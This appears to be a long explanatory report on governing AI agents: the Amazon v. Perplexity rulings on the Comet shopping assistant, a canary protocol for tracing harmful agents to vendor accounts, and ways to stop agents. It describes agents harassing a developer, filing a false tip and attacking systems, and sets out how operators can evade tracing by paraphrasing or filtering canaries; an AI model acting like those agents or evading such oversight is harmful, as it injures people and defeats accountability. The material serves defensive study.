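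Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity not to use Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity went ahead, and declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon says that it first detected Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued four days later in federal court in San Francisco.

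Amazon's complaint relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Amazon compared Perplexity to an intruder whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025). Perplexity replied that customers' login details stay on their own computers and never reach its servers (Insurance Journal, 2025).

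On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Before granting one, a judge must consider, among other things, whether the plaintiff is likely to win. According to Courthouse News, Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, the shopper's permission isn't enough to authorize Perplexity's access, because the computers belong to Amazon.

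Chesney did not seem happy with this result. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* quotes her saying at a hearing that "people ought to be allowed to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in", but that she was "kind of stuck" with a very broad statute.

Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and from creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. It was due to take effect on 17 March, but by then the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

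### Who accessed Amazon's computers

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation it had. It must also show that Perplexity obtained information by doing so and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. (These requirements come from the law firm Cooley's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.) Chesney had concentrated on authorisation, but the three appeals judges decided that Perplexity probably had not accessed anything, so they did not have to settle whose permission counts.

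Their reasoning depends on how the Assistant works. Suppose the shopper tells it to find walking boots on Amazon.

1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in her browser and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
2. Perplexity's servers work out how to proceed and send an instruction back to her computer.
3. The Assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.
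4. Amazon sends the next page to her computer, and the Assistant takes another screenshot.

Perplexity's servers never exchange anything directly with Amazon's. This mattered because the judges relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision in which "access" means entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity had received pictures from the shopper's computer and sent advice back to it. Similarly, a friend who directs the shopper round a department store by phone has not entered the store, however detailed the directions are.

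The judges also ruled out the Assistant itself as the one that accessed Amazon. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which they took to cover people and companies but not software. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reading, the shopper accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon instead described the users as intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon.com. This description has some merit, because once the shopper has typed her request, she may do nothing more while a model on Perplexity's servers chooses each click. Perplexity would then be controlling her actions as well as advising her. The judges accepted that Perplexity might send instructions but held that this was not, by itself, entry. Their test depends much more on the route the data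 takes than on who makes the decisions.

This route also let them distinguish the earlier case of *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable under the CFAA after its systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Those messages did not pass through a user's machine first, and the judges in that case had assumed, without much analysis, that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. The Assistant looked more like the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, since it clicks and buys, but neither company's servers contacted the platform's.

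The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. National Law Review reports that they were particularly concerned that if accessing Amazon this way violated the CFAA, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping or conspiring with it just because they had asked an assistant to buy something.

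The judges reached the same result under California's CDAFA, but their reasoning is harder to follow. The CDAFA also covers a person who causes unauthorised access, and Perplexity's instructions help cause every request after the shopper's first. The judges said only that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

The judges also thought that Amazon had shown little harm. Its argument that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price struck them as weak and abstract, and its security concerns did not convince them. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*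 (2026).

### The same agent in its publisher's cloud

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They considered two statutes and one product, and decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence it had then. Appeals courts in other parts of the country can disagree.

Suppose the shopper instead uses an agent that runs in its publisher's cloud, like ChatGPT Agent. The publisher's machine then sends the requests to the retailer and receives the pages. This publisher is more like a friend who goes to the shop for her, whereas Perplexity was like a friend giving her directions by phone.

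When an agent doesn't use the customer's computer as a relay, it is easier to argue that its publisher has entered the retailer's system. Cooley advises developers that such agents carry more legal risk. National Law Review lists other facts that could change the result, such as a provider that controls the login details or an agent that acts without a specific instruction from the user.

The publisher would not necessarily lose, because the shopper still started the task, and courts have sometimes given that a lot of weight. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, cites a copyright case about Cablevision in his comments on McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Cablevision's service recorded television programmes on the company's own equipment, but the court held that the customers had made the copies because they had pressed the button.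 A judge might similarly attribute a cloud agent's actions to the shopper who started the task.

Even if the publisher did access the retailer's computers, the retailer would still have to show that the access was without authorisation. A judge would then have to decide whether the shopper's permission is enough when the retailer has refused, a question the Ninth Circuit avoided. *Power Ventures* suggests that it is not. The answer may also depend on what the agent looks at. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that copying publicly available data is not access without authorisation, so an agent that only compares prices on public pages should be fairly safe from the CFAA wherever it runs.

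The table applies this reasoning to several ways of running an agent. The Ninth Circuit has ruled only on the browser assistant, so the other entries are predictions.

| Arrangement | Whose machine contacts the retailer | The retailer's CFAA claim against the agent's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant in the shopper's browser, guided by the publisher's servers | The shopper's | Unlikely to succeed |
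| Self-hosted agent on the shopper's own computer | The shopper's | Weaker still, since the maker takes no part in the purchase |
| Cloud agent that reads public pages | The publisher's | Weak, because of *hiQ* |
| Cloud agent logged in to the shopper's account | The publisher's | Open, and considerably stronger |
| Agent that orders through accounts the publisher manages, as Amazon says "Buy with Pro" did | Probably the publisher's | Probably the strongest, since there is no customer's login to rely on |

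As a result, publishers now have a legal reason to put agents on customers' own computers, where they are hardest for platforms to detect and least likely to sign their requests.

The line may also be hard to apply. Goldman expects courts to examine closely what each company does to help its users, and to treat the company as the responsible party if it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. He warns that this could lead to inconsistent decisions and high legal costs, which Amazon can afford more easily than a small agent developer or a boot retailer can.

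### What platforms can still do

The August ruling lifted an order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to admit Comet. Amazon can still try to detect and block Comet, as it has blocked dozens of other outside agents, and the ruling gave shoppers no right to have their agents admitted.

Platforms can also use contracts. In a footnote, the judges said that their decision did not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". This wording refers to users, who agree to Amazon's conditions when they use their accounts, but a company whose software runs in a user's browser may never have agreed to anything. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's message to people who tried to shop with Muse likewise referred to conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

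So the most straightforward contract claim is against the customer, whom the platform wants to keep. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, under the CFAA or on other grounds. A CFAA claim against an ordinary shopper looks weak, because under *Van Buren* a person who is allowed to see information does not break that law by looking at it for a forbidden purpose. A breach of contract claim is easier to make, but Amazon is more likely to cancel the shopper's order or close her account than to sue her.

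Other claims can reach the company that makes the agent. Ropes & Gray mentions unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with somebody's property, in this case a server. LinkedIn, for example, lost to hiQ on the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment for LinkedIn and a permanent injunction. However, a platform might find it harder to show that the maker of a browser had broken terms that applied to it.

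Goldman discusses an older case that is closer to Amazon's, the 2007 decision in Ticketmaster's suit against RMG. As he understands the murky facts, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce concert tickets. The brokers ran the software, but RMG passed their requests through many network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, which suggests that a company can be liable for helping its customers get around a platform's defences even if the customers run the software themselves.

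On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin. It also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. This is an allegation, but it could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on what those servers did.

Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). This would fit the August reasoning, because an employee who opens Amazon's site to test the Assistant is a person accessing it for Perplexity. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had then removed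 parts of the lawsuit but let Amazon try to prove its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. Those devices may be treated separately because the assistant sends its traffic by a different route on them, but this is a guess.

### May a user delegate whatever she may do herself?

The judges could decide who had accessed Amazon without deciding whether a platform should be able to refuse a customer's agent. Supporters of agents argue from a principle of delegation, under which a shopper who may compare boots and order a pair herself may also have software do it for her. Some call such software an "agent advocate" because it works for her, not the platform. Perplexity says it is defending "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want". According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity told the court that if Amazon won,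 any platform could block outside agents regardless of what its users wanted.

A platform can reply that this assumes what Perplexity needs to prove. The shopper uses her account on the platform's terms, and if they exclude agents, she isn't allowed to send one. But by that reasoning a platform could also forbid her to use a password manager or a screen reader, and she probably wouldn't notice the clause until she was blocked. Goldman worries about a "thicket" of such terms, in which people would have to research whether they had permission to visit each site. He also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon when it had made its wishes so clear, and he doesn't think there is an easy answer.

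The platform has a better argument for exclusion when agents do what no customer could do by hand. Each of the ticket brokers was free to buy concert tickets, but software let them take the scarce ones before other people had a chance. An agent should be bound by its user's limits, so that a shopper who may buy two tickets can't get twenty by sending an agent. However, a platform can enforce this by applying the same limit to everyone, without excluding agents.

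Security is harder to address this way. Chesney found strong evidence that Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers, and if that information leaked, some angry customers would complain to Amazon. Perplexity's supporters can reply that the information belongs to the shopper and that she chose to share it, which is a good answer if she knew what she was sharing. In November 2026 two Californians sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet had sent it the full address of every page they visited, even after they had turned off the relevant setting. No court has ruled on the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. If the claim is true, at least some users had not agreed to share the data Comet sent.

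A platform dealing with a leak or a fraudulent order also has good reason to want to know which software was involved. Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant is the weakest part of its position, though it had a practical reason. Amazon had already said no, so identifying the Assistant would have got it blocked. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would be easier to defend if platforms, in return, had to give a reason related to the particular agent before excluding it.

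Perplexity also argues that Amazon's real motive is advertising. "AI agents don't have eyeballs", it told the court in a filing quoted in Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026). Amazon denied this and said that its reputation would suffer if Comet caused customers to miss cheaper products or faster delivery. That is a weak argument for a ban, because shoppers can stop using an agent that gives them bad results. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that he expected to work with other companies' agents over time. Amazon can reasonably say that it wants to agree on security terms with each partner first, but that would let it choose which agents could compete with its own.

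Groups that do not sell shopping agents supported Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed a brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed another (ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026)). They warned that Amazon's interpretation of the anti-hacking laws would discourage public-interest journalism and research, according to a summary in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Journalists and researchers also use automated tools to collect information from websites, often against the wishes of the companies that run them.

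This is a strong reason not to treat the use of an unwelcome tool as a break-in, because a reporter who risks prosecution may drop the story. It is a weaker reason to make platforms admit every agent. A newspaper can survive having its software blocked by one site, and a retailer that slows down a visitor who loads thousands of pages is not threatening anyone with prosecution.

The harm a refusal does to the user also depends on which platform refuses. Amazon is harder to avoid than the boot retailer and has a rival agent to protect, so the case for making it explain its refusals is stronger. The CFAA does not distinguish between large and small platforms. Any duty on large platforms to admit outside agents would have to come from competition law or from new legislation, in which Ropes & Gray sees growing interest.

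## Tracing a harmful agent to the responsible account

Amazon knew whom to sue over Comet because Comet is a well-known product with a company behind it. But when an unknown agent places and cancels hundreds of orders at a boot retailer, the retailer doesn't know whom to contact. It can close the agent's customer accounts, but the agent can open new ones. To reach the operator, someone has to link the agent's activity at the shop to the account that pays for its model calls. Chocron and colleagues call this agent attribution, and believe they are the first to define it as a distinct problem.

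### Where an ordinary investigation gets stuck

An IP address in the retailer's logs leads at best to the company that rents out the machine, and an operator who wants to hide can send traffic through other people's connections. The customer accounts may be registered with disposable email addresses. Behavioural detection can show that the visitor is an agent, but not which of a vendor's millions of accounts is running it. A signed request would identify the publisher, but the agent may not sign its requests.

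Investigators can still solve a single case. A court can order the cloud company to say who rented the machine, and that customer's records may lead to the model vendor. This should often work when the operator has misconfigured an agent and has no reason to hide. But each step has to wait for the one before, and the investigation can go no further if one of the companies has deleted its records. Hugging Face had skilled staff and some of the agents' own logs, but still took nine days to learn who was responsible.

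The larger difficulty is volume. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a romance-scam agent that holds hundreds of conversations at once. Each victim knows only a fake name and a disposable account, so the police could open hundreds of investigations without noticing that they all concern one operator.

The retailer could instead ask the big vendors directly to search their sessions for its web address. This might work for a small shop, whose address may appear in only a few of a vendor's sessions that afternoon, but the address of a site as busy as Amazon would match far too many. Chocron and colleagues consider asking vendors hopeless in general, because a report that some agent caused trouble gives a vendor nothing to search for. They propose giving the vendor something rarer than a web address to look for.

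### Planting a signal in what the agent reads

The protocol involves five parties: the agent, its operator, the model vendor, the victim (here the retailer) and an authority. The victim reports the problem to the authority, which could be a police force or a company that has registered with the vendor in advance. Only the authority can ask the vendor to search. This limits the vendor's workload and is meant to prevent people from using the system to unmask anyone they like.

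The authority relies on a canary. In the retailer's case, the four steps might go like this.

1. **Inject.** The authority generates a random string, and the retailer shows it to the suspect visitor, perhaps as a reference number on the order page. They record when the agent loads the page.
2. **Request.** The authority sends the string and the time to every vendor that takes part, since it doesn't yet know whose model the agent uses.
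3. **Search.** The agent's software has passed the page to its model, so the string is now in one vendor's logs. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active around that time.
4. **Return.** The vendor that finds the string can see which account the session belongs to. It can warn the operator itself, or give the account details to the authority where the law allows.

A random string is a lexical canary, meaning the vendor looks for an exact match. Text the agent has already read also works, if it is long enough to be unique among the sessions in the time window. The retailer showed the agent a different order number each time, so it may have hundreds of canaries it never planted.

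An operator who knows about canaries can filter out strange strings or have a second model paraphrase everything before the agent's model sees it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues propose semantic canaries, which are traits of style, topic or layout that a classifier can recognise after the wording has changed. For example, someone talking to a scam agent could keep asking rhetorical questions or returning to one subject. The authority should choose signals that the agent needs for its task. A hacking agent has to read filenames to navigate a computer, so an operator who removes them also spoils the attack.

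An authority or victim who can communicate with the agent can place the canary directly, for example in a reply to its message. Scott Shambaugh could have tried this, since the agent that attacked him was following the discussion of its rejected code. A random string in his reply would probably have reached whichever vendor's model the agent was using then. The agent's operator switched between vendors, so an authority would have had to ask each of them, but one match could have been enough to find an account.

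When nobody can contact the agent, the authority places canaries indirectly, by leaving them where it expects the agent to go, with a trigger that records when the agent reads them. This is fairly easy if the agent keeps harassing the same person or is working through a company's staff list. It is much harder if the authority knows only what type of organisation the agent attacks, because it would have to plant canaries at many organisations that the agent may never visit.

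### How many signals have to match

One random string is enough to identify a session, because it is very unlikely to appear by chance. A semantic signal is much more likely to, so the authority plants several, k in total, and the vendor counts a session as a match if it finds at least m of them in the time window.

Suppose each signal occurs naturally in 10% of unrelated sessions, the vendor detects each planted signal 90% of the time, and all the signals are independent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, exactly three signals can appear by chance in ten ways, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9², for a total of 0.81%. Adding the chances of four or five signals raises the total to 0.86%. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

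| Rule | Innocent matches in 10,000 sessions | Innocent matches in 1,000,000 sessions | Chance of finding the true session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 86 | 8,560 | 99% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03 | 3 | 95% |

The stricter rule misses the true session slightly more often but flags far fewer innocent people. Even so, a vendor with a million sessions in the window would expect three innocent matches and at most one correct match. If five vendors of that size searched, they would expect about 15 innocent matches in total, and four of the five would have only innocent matches.

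Real signals are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all nine are typical of pushy sales pages, and one session in 1,000 involves such a page. If each signal has an 80% chance of appearing in those sessions, the 7-of-9 rule would match 74% of them. That adds about 740 innocent matches per million sessions, even though these pages barely change how often each signal appears overall. A vendor should measure how often the signals appear together in its real traffic before it trusts a match.

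### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries in three settings over two rounds of experiments. The second round used more types of signal on web pages and more determined attempts to remove them.

The tests on communication agents used chats and forum threads that the language model Qwen wrote from 21 harmless situations, such as customer support, and 21 malicious ones, such as scams and harassment. When the agent passed messages on unchanged, the search found exact strings nearly every time, with almost no false matches. After a second Qwen model paraphrased the messages, only about a fifth of the strings survived. The semantic signals came from a list of 31 habits of speech and argument. They caused more false matches in forum threads than in chats, because longer texts contain more of these habits by chance.

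The web tests used 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Many agents clean up a page before passing it to their model, so Chocron and colleagues tested seven cleaning methods. Strings hidden in a page's code often disappeared. Each string in the visible text survived more than 60% of the time, even under the harshest method, in which a language model extracted the content. The retailer should therefore put its reference number where a customer could read it.

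In the cyber tests, an agent tried to break into 15 websites that the researchers had built with deliberate security flaws. The table gives results for semantic signals. The chat and web figures are from the first round, and the cyber figures are from the second.

| Setting | Signals planted | Matches required | Marked sessions found | Found after an evasive rewrite | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
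|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 | 7 | Almost 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | Almost 100% | 82% | None of about 7,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 7 | 5 | 100% | 97%, or 84% if the rewriter knew the list of possible signals | 3.8% |

The false-match rates are low for a laboratory test but high for a large vendor, because a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false matches in a million sessions. Even the web result, with no false matches in about 7,000 pages, is compatible with a true rate of about 400 per million. For the hacking exercises, a stricter classifier reduced false matches to 0.1% but found only 72% of the marked sessions. Chocron and colleagues say they chose the setting in the table after seeing the results, so a fresh test might go somewhat worse.

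With these error rates, semantic signals can shorten the list of suspects but can't establish which account is responsible. Chocron and colleagues intend the vendor's staff to review a ranked list before anyone acts. An authority should try an exact string first, even when it suspects evasion, because many operators won't have built a filter.

Evasion is possible but can make the agent less effective. When a filter removed identifying strings from what the hacking agent read, the agent's success rate fell from 51% to 9%. The effect of removing semantic signals was less clear because there were too few runs to distinguish it from chance.

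Searching for exact strings should be practical, because a vendor has to search only the sessions in the time window, not its whole archive, and can split the work between many machines. Chocron and colleagues timed the search on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, far fewer than a large vendor would have. Searching the text as tokens, the word fragments a model reads, was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter.

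Semantic searches need more resources. The classifier for chats reads the model's internal state, which is 6,656 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the internal state for a 100,000-token session would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, while the text would take up less than one megabyte. A vendor is unlikely to keep that much data for long, so it would need to receive the search request very soon after the session or use a classifier that reads the text instead.

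None of these tests used a vendor's real logs. In the chat tests, Qwen models wrote the conversations, inserted the signals, paraphrased them and supplied the data for detecting them, so the results may be worse with a mixture of models. The semantic signals in the later web-page tests could also be awkward for a real business. The authority plants them by rewriting the page to include features of particular kinds of website, such as casinos and religious sites, which a boot retailer would not want its human customers to see.

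### When there is nothing to find

The protocol depends on logs, but some vendors promise their business customers not to keep them. Even if a vendor stores logs for 72 hours, an authority that hears about an incident on Friday evening and requests them on Tuesday may be too late. Services Australia took 83 days to learn that an agent had been in its portal.

Chocron and colleagues also assume that vendors will search honestly and won't warn the operator, because cheating would damage their reputation and expose them to legal trouble. This is plausible for the largest companies, but many smaller companies host open-weight models, and an operator who fears being traced can pick one that doesn't take part. Public authorities can pressure a vendor once they know which one to ask. For example, California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over security incidents involving its own models,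 according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Victims also need an authority willing to act for them. A bank losing money to scam agents will probably find one, but Shambaugh would have had to persuade a police force or another registered body that an unpleasant article justified searching several companies' records.

The agent also has to read the canary string. The agent that sent the false murder tip in Philadelphia filled in one form and left, so it would not have read a canary planted afterwards. Some agents work from screenshots, so the vendor receives the string as part of an image. A text search will miss it unless the vendor also extracts text from stored images.

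For a self-hosted agent, investigators have no vendor to ask. Chocron and colleagues cite two cases as evidence that even capable attackers use vendors. In one, reported by Anthropic, a suspected Chinese state group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets. In the other, a lone attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against Mexican government bodies. These cases show that some serious attackers use hosted models, but not how many avoid them, since a vendor can't report on an attacker who never used its service. Open-weight models are also good enough for some demanding security work, as Hugging Face found when it used one to investigate a break-in to its own systems.

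The method is therefore likely to work best on careless operators. It would still be useful, because Chocron and colleagues expect most harm from agents in the near future to be unintentional.

### When the account holder is not to blame

A match shows that a session contained the string, but sessions other than the harmful agent's may contain it too. A customer might paste the retailer's order page into a chatbot to ask about it. Someone could also copy the string into an email that a rival's assistant will read, to get the rival blamed. The retailer can reduce this risk by showing each string to only one visitor. The vendor should also check whether the session contains the harmful actions, such as hundreds of cancelled orders, before it treats the match as evidence.

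Tracing an agent to the correct session may not identify the person responsible. The account may belong to a company like HubSpot, which would have to search its own records to find the customer who built the agent. Someone may be using a stolen key, in which case the account holder is another victim. Or a malicious web page may have hijacked an honest operator's agent. The trace is still useful then because the operator can stop the agent, but it would be unfair to treat her as the attacker.

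### Who may ask for a name

People could misuse a system for tracing agents. For example, a retailer might claim that an anonymous agent was overloading its site in order to find out who was watching its prices.

Governments may be tempted as well. The US Justice Department has subpoenaed Reddit and X for the names, addresses and banking details behind at least two anonymous accounts that criticised immigration enforcement, according to The Spokesman-Review's *The DOJ wants to know who on Reddit and X is criticizing*. Court records show that officials dropped earlier demands, which did not need a judge's approval, when users challenged them. In at least two cases, officials then sought grand jury subpoenas. The users' lawyers think the investigations may concern threats or the publication of an officer's location, but deny that their clients committed crimes. The department declined to comment.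 The users could fight the subpoenas only because the platforms notified them.

The closest legal precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous locations. The police narrowed the list in two stages, and Google then identified three users, including the man who later pleaded guilty. The court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches.

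The police therefore need a warrant for such data, but the court left lower courts to decide whether this particular warrant was valid (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). The requirement applies even to a short time window, according to Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment*.

Like the search in *Chatrie*, a canary search starts without a suspect and goes through the records of everyone who was active at the time. It is much more precise when the canary is a random string, because few innocent people will have read a string that the retailer showed to one visitor, while plenty walk past a bank. A loose semantic search is closer to the *Chatrie* search and could match many more people. Chatrie's lawyers warned that police could draw their boundary around a church or a political rally. Police could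 similarly plant a canary on a protest group's website and ask vendors whose agents had read it.

*Chatrie* concerned phone locations, and courts may treat AI logs differently. Common Dreams' *When Thought Becomes Record in the Age of AI* quotes a federal judge in New York who wrote in February 2026 that a defendant who had shared legally privileged information with Claude had given up the privilege "just as if he had shared it with any other third party". The remark concerned lawyer-client confidentiality, so it doesn't settle when police need a warrant for a vendor's logs. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a private company that acted as an authority would need other rules.

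Chocron and colleagues want requests to come only from bodies with a legitimate interest, under a clear policy and legal process. They also want vendors to log every request and review it before revealing anything. They don't specify how much legal process each kind of request needs, but it seems reasonable to require more when the requester will learn more.

| What the requester wants | A reasonable requirement |
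|---|---|
| The vendor searches for a unique string and warns the account holder, without giving anyone a name | A report of harm from a registered authority, which the vendor checks against the session |
| The vendor keeps the matching session from deletion | The same report, with an expiry date in case no court order follows |
| The vendor names the account holder to a private victim | A court order, after the account holder has had a chance to object anonymously |
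| The vendor names the account holder to the police | A warrant that states the suspected offence, the signal and the time window |
| The vendor looks for semantic signals on behalf of the police | A warrant before the search begins, with a limit on how many sessions anyone may read |

The boot retailer may need only the request in the first row. If the operator fixes the agent after a warning, the cancellations stop and the retailer doesn't need to know who she is. The retailer would need her name to claim compensation, and a judge could then decide whether the claim was serious enough to justify disclosing it.

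Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor keeps an investigation secret from the operator, which is hard to reconcile with a right to object. An honest operator needs to hear about the problem as soon as possible, but a warning may also give a scammer time to move the money and disappear. Vendors should therefore normally notify account holders before disclosing their names, and a judge should be able to delay the notice for a fixed period if there is evidence that it would help a criminal. In an emergency, such as an attack on a hospital, the vendor might have to disclose the name first and have a judge review the decision within days.

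An authority that invents or exaggerates harm should lose its registration. Vendors could also publish how many requests they receive from each authority and how many they refuse, so that outsiders could spot an authority that asks unusually often.

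## Stopping an agent from outside and securing the evidence

Tracing an agent to an account can take days, and the boot retailer can't let hundreds of orders and cancellations continue in the meantime. It can cut the agent off from its own systems without knowing whose agent it is. Hugging Face did this in July, when it cut off the intruders a week before anyone knew they came from OpenAI. But an agent that loses access to one shop can go to another, and the retailer needs help from other people to stop it there.

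The table lists the steps roughly in the order the retailer can take them. The times are estimates for an organisation that already knows whom to contact.

| Step | Who can take it | How fast | What keeps going | Who may suffer by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests | The retailer | Seconds to minutes | The agent, everywhere else | Customers who share its address or resemble it |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds to hours | Accounts at other sites | The customer; honest software that uses the same key |
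| Freeze payments | The retailer for its own orders; a bank or card issuer for the rest | Minutes for its own orders, hours or days for the rest | Anything that costs nothing | Customers whose cards stop working; sellers awaiting payment |
| Remove packages or posts | The site that hosts them | Hours to days | Copies that people have already downloaded or shared | Authors of fair criticism; programmers who need the package |
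| Suspend the model account | The model vendor | Seconds after a decision that may take days | The operator's software, perhaps with another vendor's model | Other customers behind the same account |
| Shut down the machine or its connection | The hosting or network company | Minutes after a decision that may take days | Copies on other machines | Anyone else who relies on that machine |
| Obtain a court order | A judge | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Whatever the order doesn't cover | People with a legitimate use for the agent |

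### Using each control

The retailer should start with the narrowest restriction that works. If all the orders come from six accounts, it can hold only those accounts' orders. Blocking a network address may also shut out an office or university whose staff share it. The retailer can also slow the agent down, for example by limiting it to one order an hour.

Revocation, which means cancelling a password, key or token, takes more care. Changing a customer's password may not log the agent out, because the agent may hold a session token that still works. Servers can also check some tokens without contacting the system that issued them, so a cancelled token may work until it expires. If the token lasts an hour, the agent could have up to an hour of access after the retailer thinks it has cancelled the token. In the TechRadar opinion article, the Mitiga executive recommends giving each agent its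 own short-lived credential, which would shorten that gap.

An AI company usually can't cancel tokens that a retailer issued. According to the article, AI laboratories should revoke the credentials "under the organization's control" after an incident, under US government guidance from October. Tokens that a shop or employer issued will stay valid until the shop or employer cancels them.

When an agent is making purchases, the retailer can stop shipping suspicious orders and easily resume in the morning. If it hasn't yet collected the money, it can cancel the order and release the hold on the customer's card. The card issuer can block the card, which stops the agent from using it at any retailer but may also leave the customer unable to buy food.

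Removing published material mainly prevents further spread. When the administrators of a package repository such as PyPI take down a malicious package, they stop new installations but don't repair machines that have already run it. Fifteen systems ran the package that Mythos 5 published, and each would have needed its own check. When someone complains about a post, the site also has to decide whether the complaint is justified. If a blog host removed every article that someone named in it disliked, Scott Shambaugh could have had the agent's attack on him taken down, but a dishonest company could also suppress accurate reporting.

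The model vendor can stop the agent at every site at once if someone has found the right account. But suspending the account leaves the operator's software running, and the operator can connect it to another vendor's model, as MJ Rathbun's operator could easily have done. Before suspending an account, the vendor should check who else depends on it, because an account belonging to a company like HubSpot may support thousands of unrelated agents.

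The vendor may have milder options. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide for companies that run AI systems, suggests disabling a tool, limiting the rate of requests or requiring a person's approval. It also lists user complaints as a way to discover incidents, and makes an "incident commander" responsible for deciding whether to take a model offline. The retailer's complaint therefore has to get from a support inbox to that person, which is more likely if it includes exact times, account names and the text that the agent read.

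Hosting companies face a similar choice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly from a Modal customer's application. Shutting it down would have interrupted the customer's business without stopping the models, which were running at OpenAI. A host can sometimes block a machine's outgoing traffic instead, which contains the agent and keeps the disk intact for investigators.

A court order is usually too slow to stop an incident in progress. Amazon waited four months for its injunction against Perplexity, and the injunction never took effect. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but they need evidence and someone to direct the order to. If the operator is unknown, an order may still help the retailer get a vendor or host to act or to keep records it would otherwise delete.

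### Emergency stops inside the companies

The companies that run agents can stop them much faster. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping any job on its research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works.

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and the job's code gets a unique ID from Control Room. If a model will act as an agent, the job also needs an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that it is safe enough to run.
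2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
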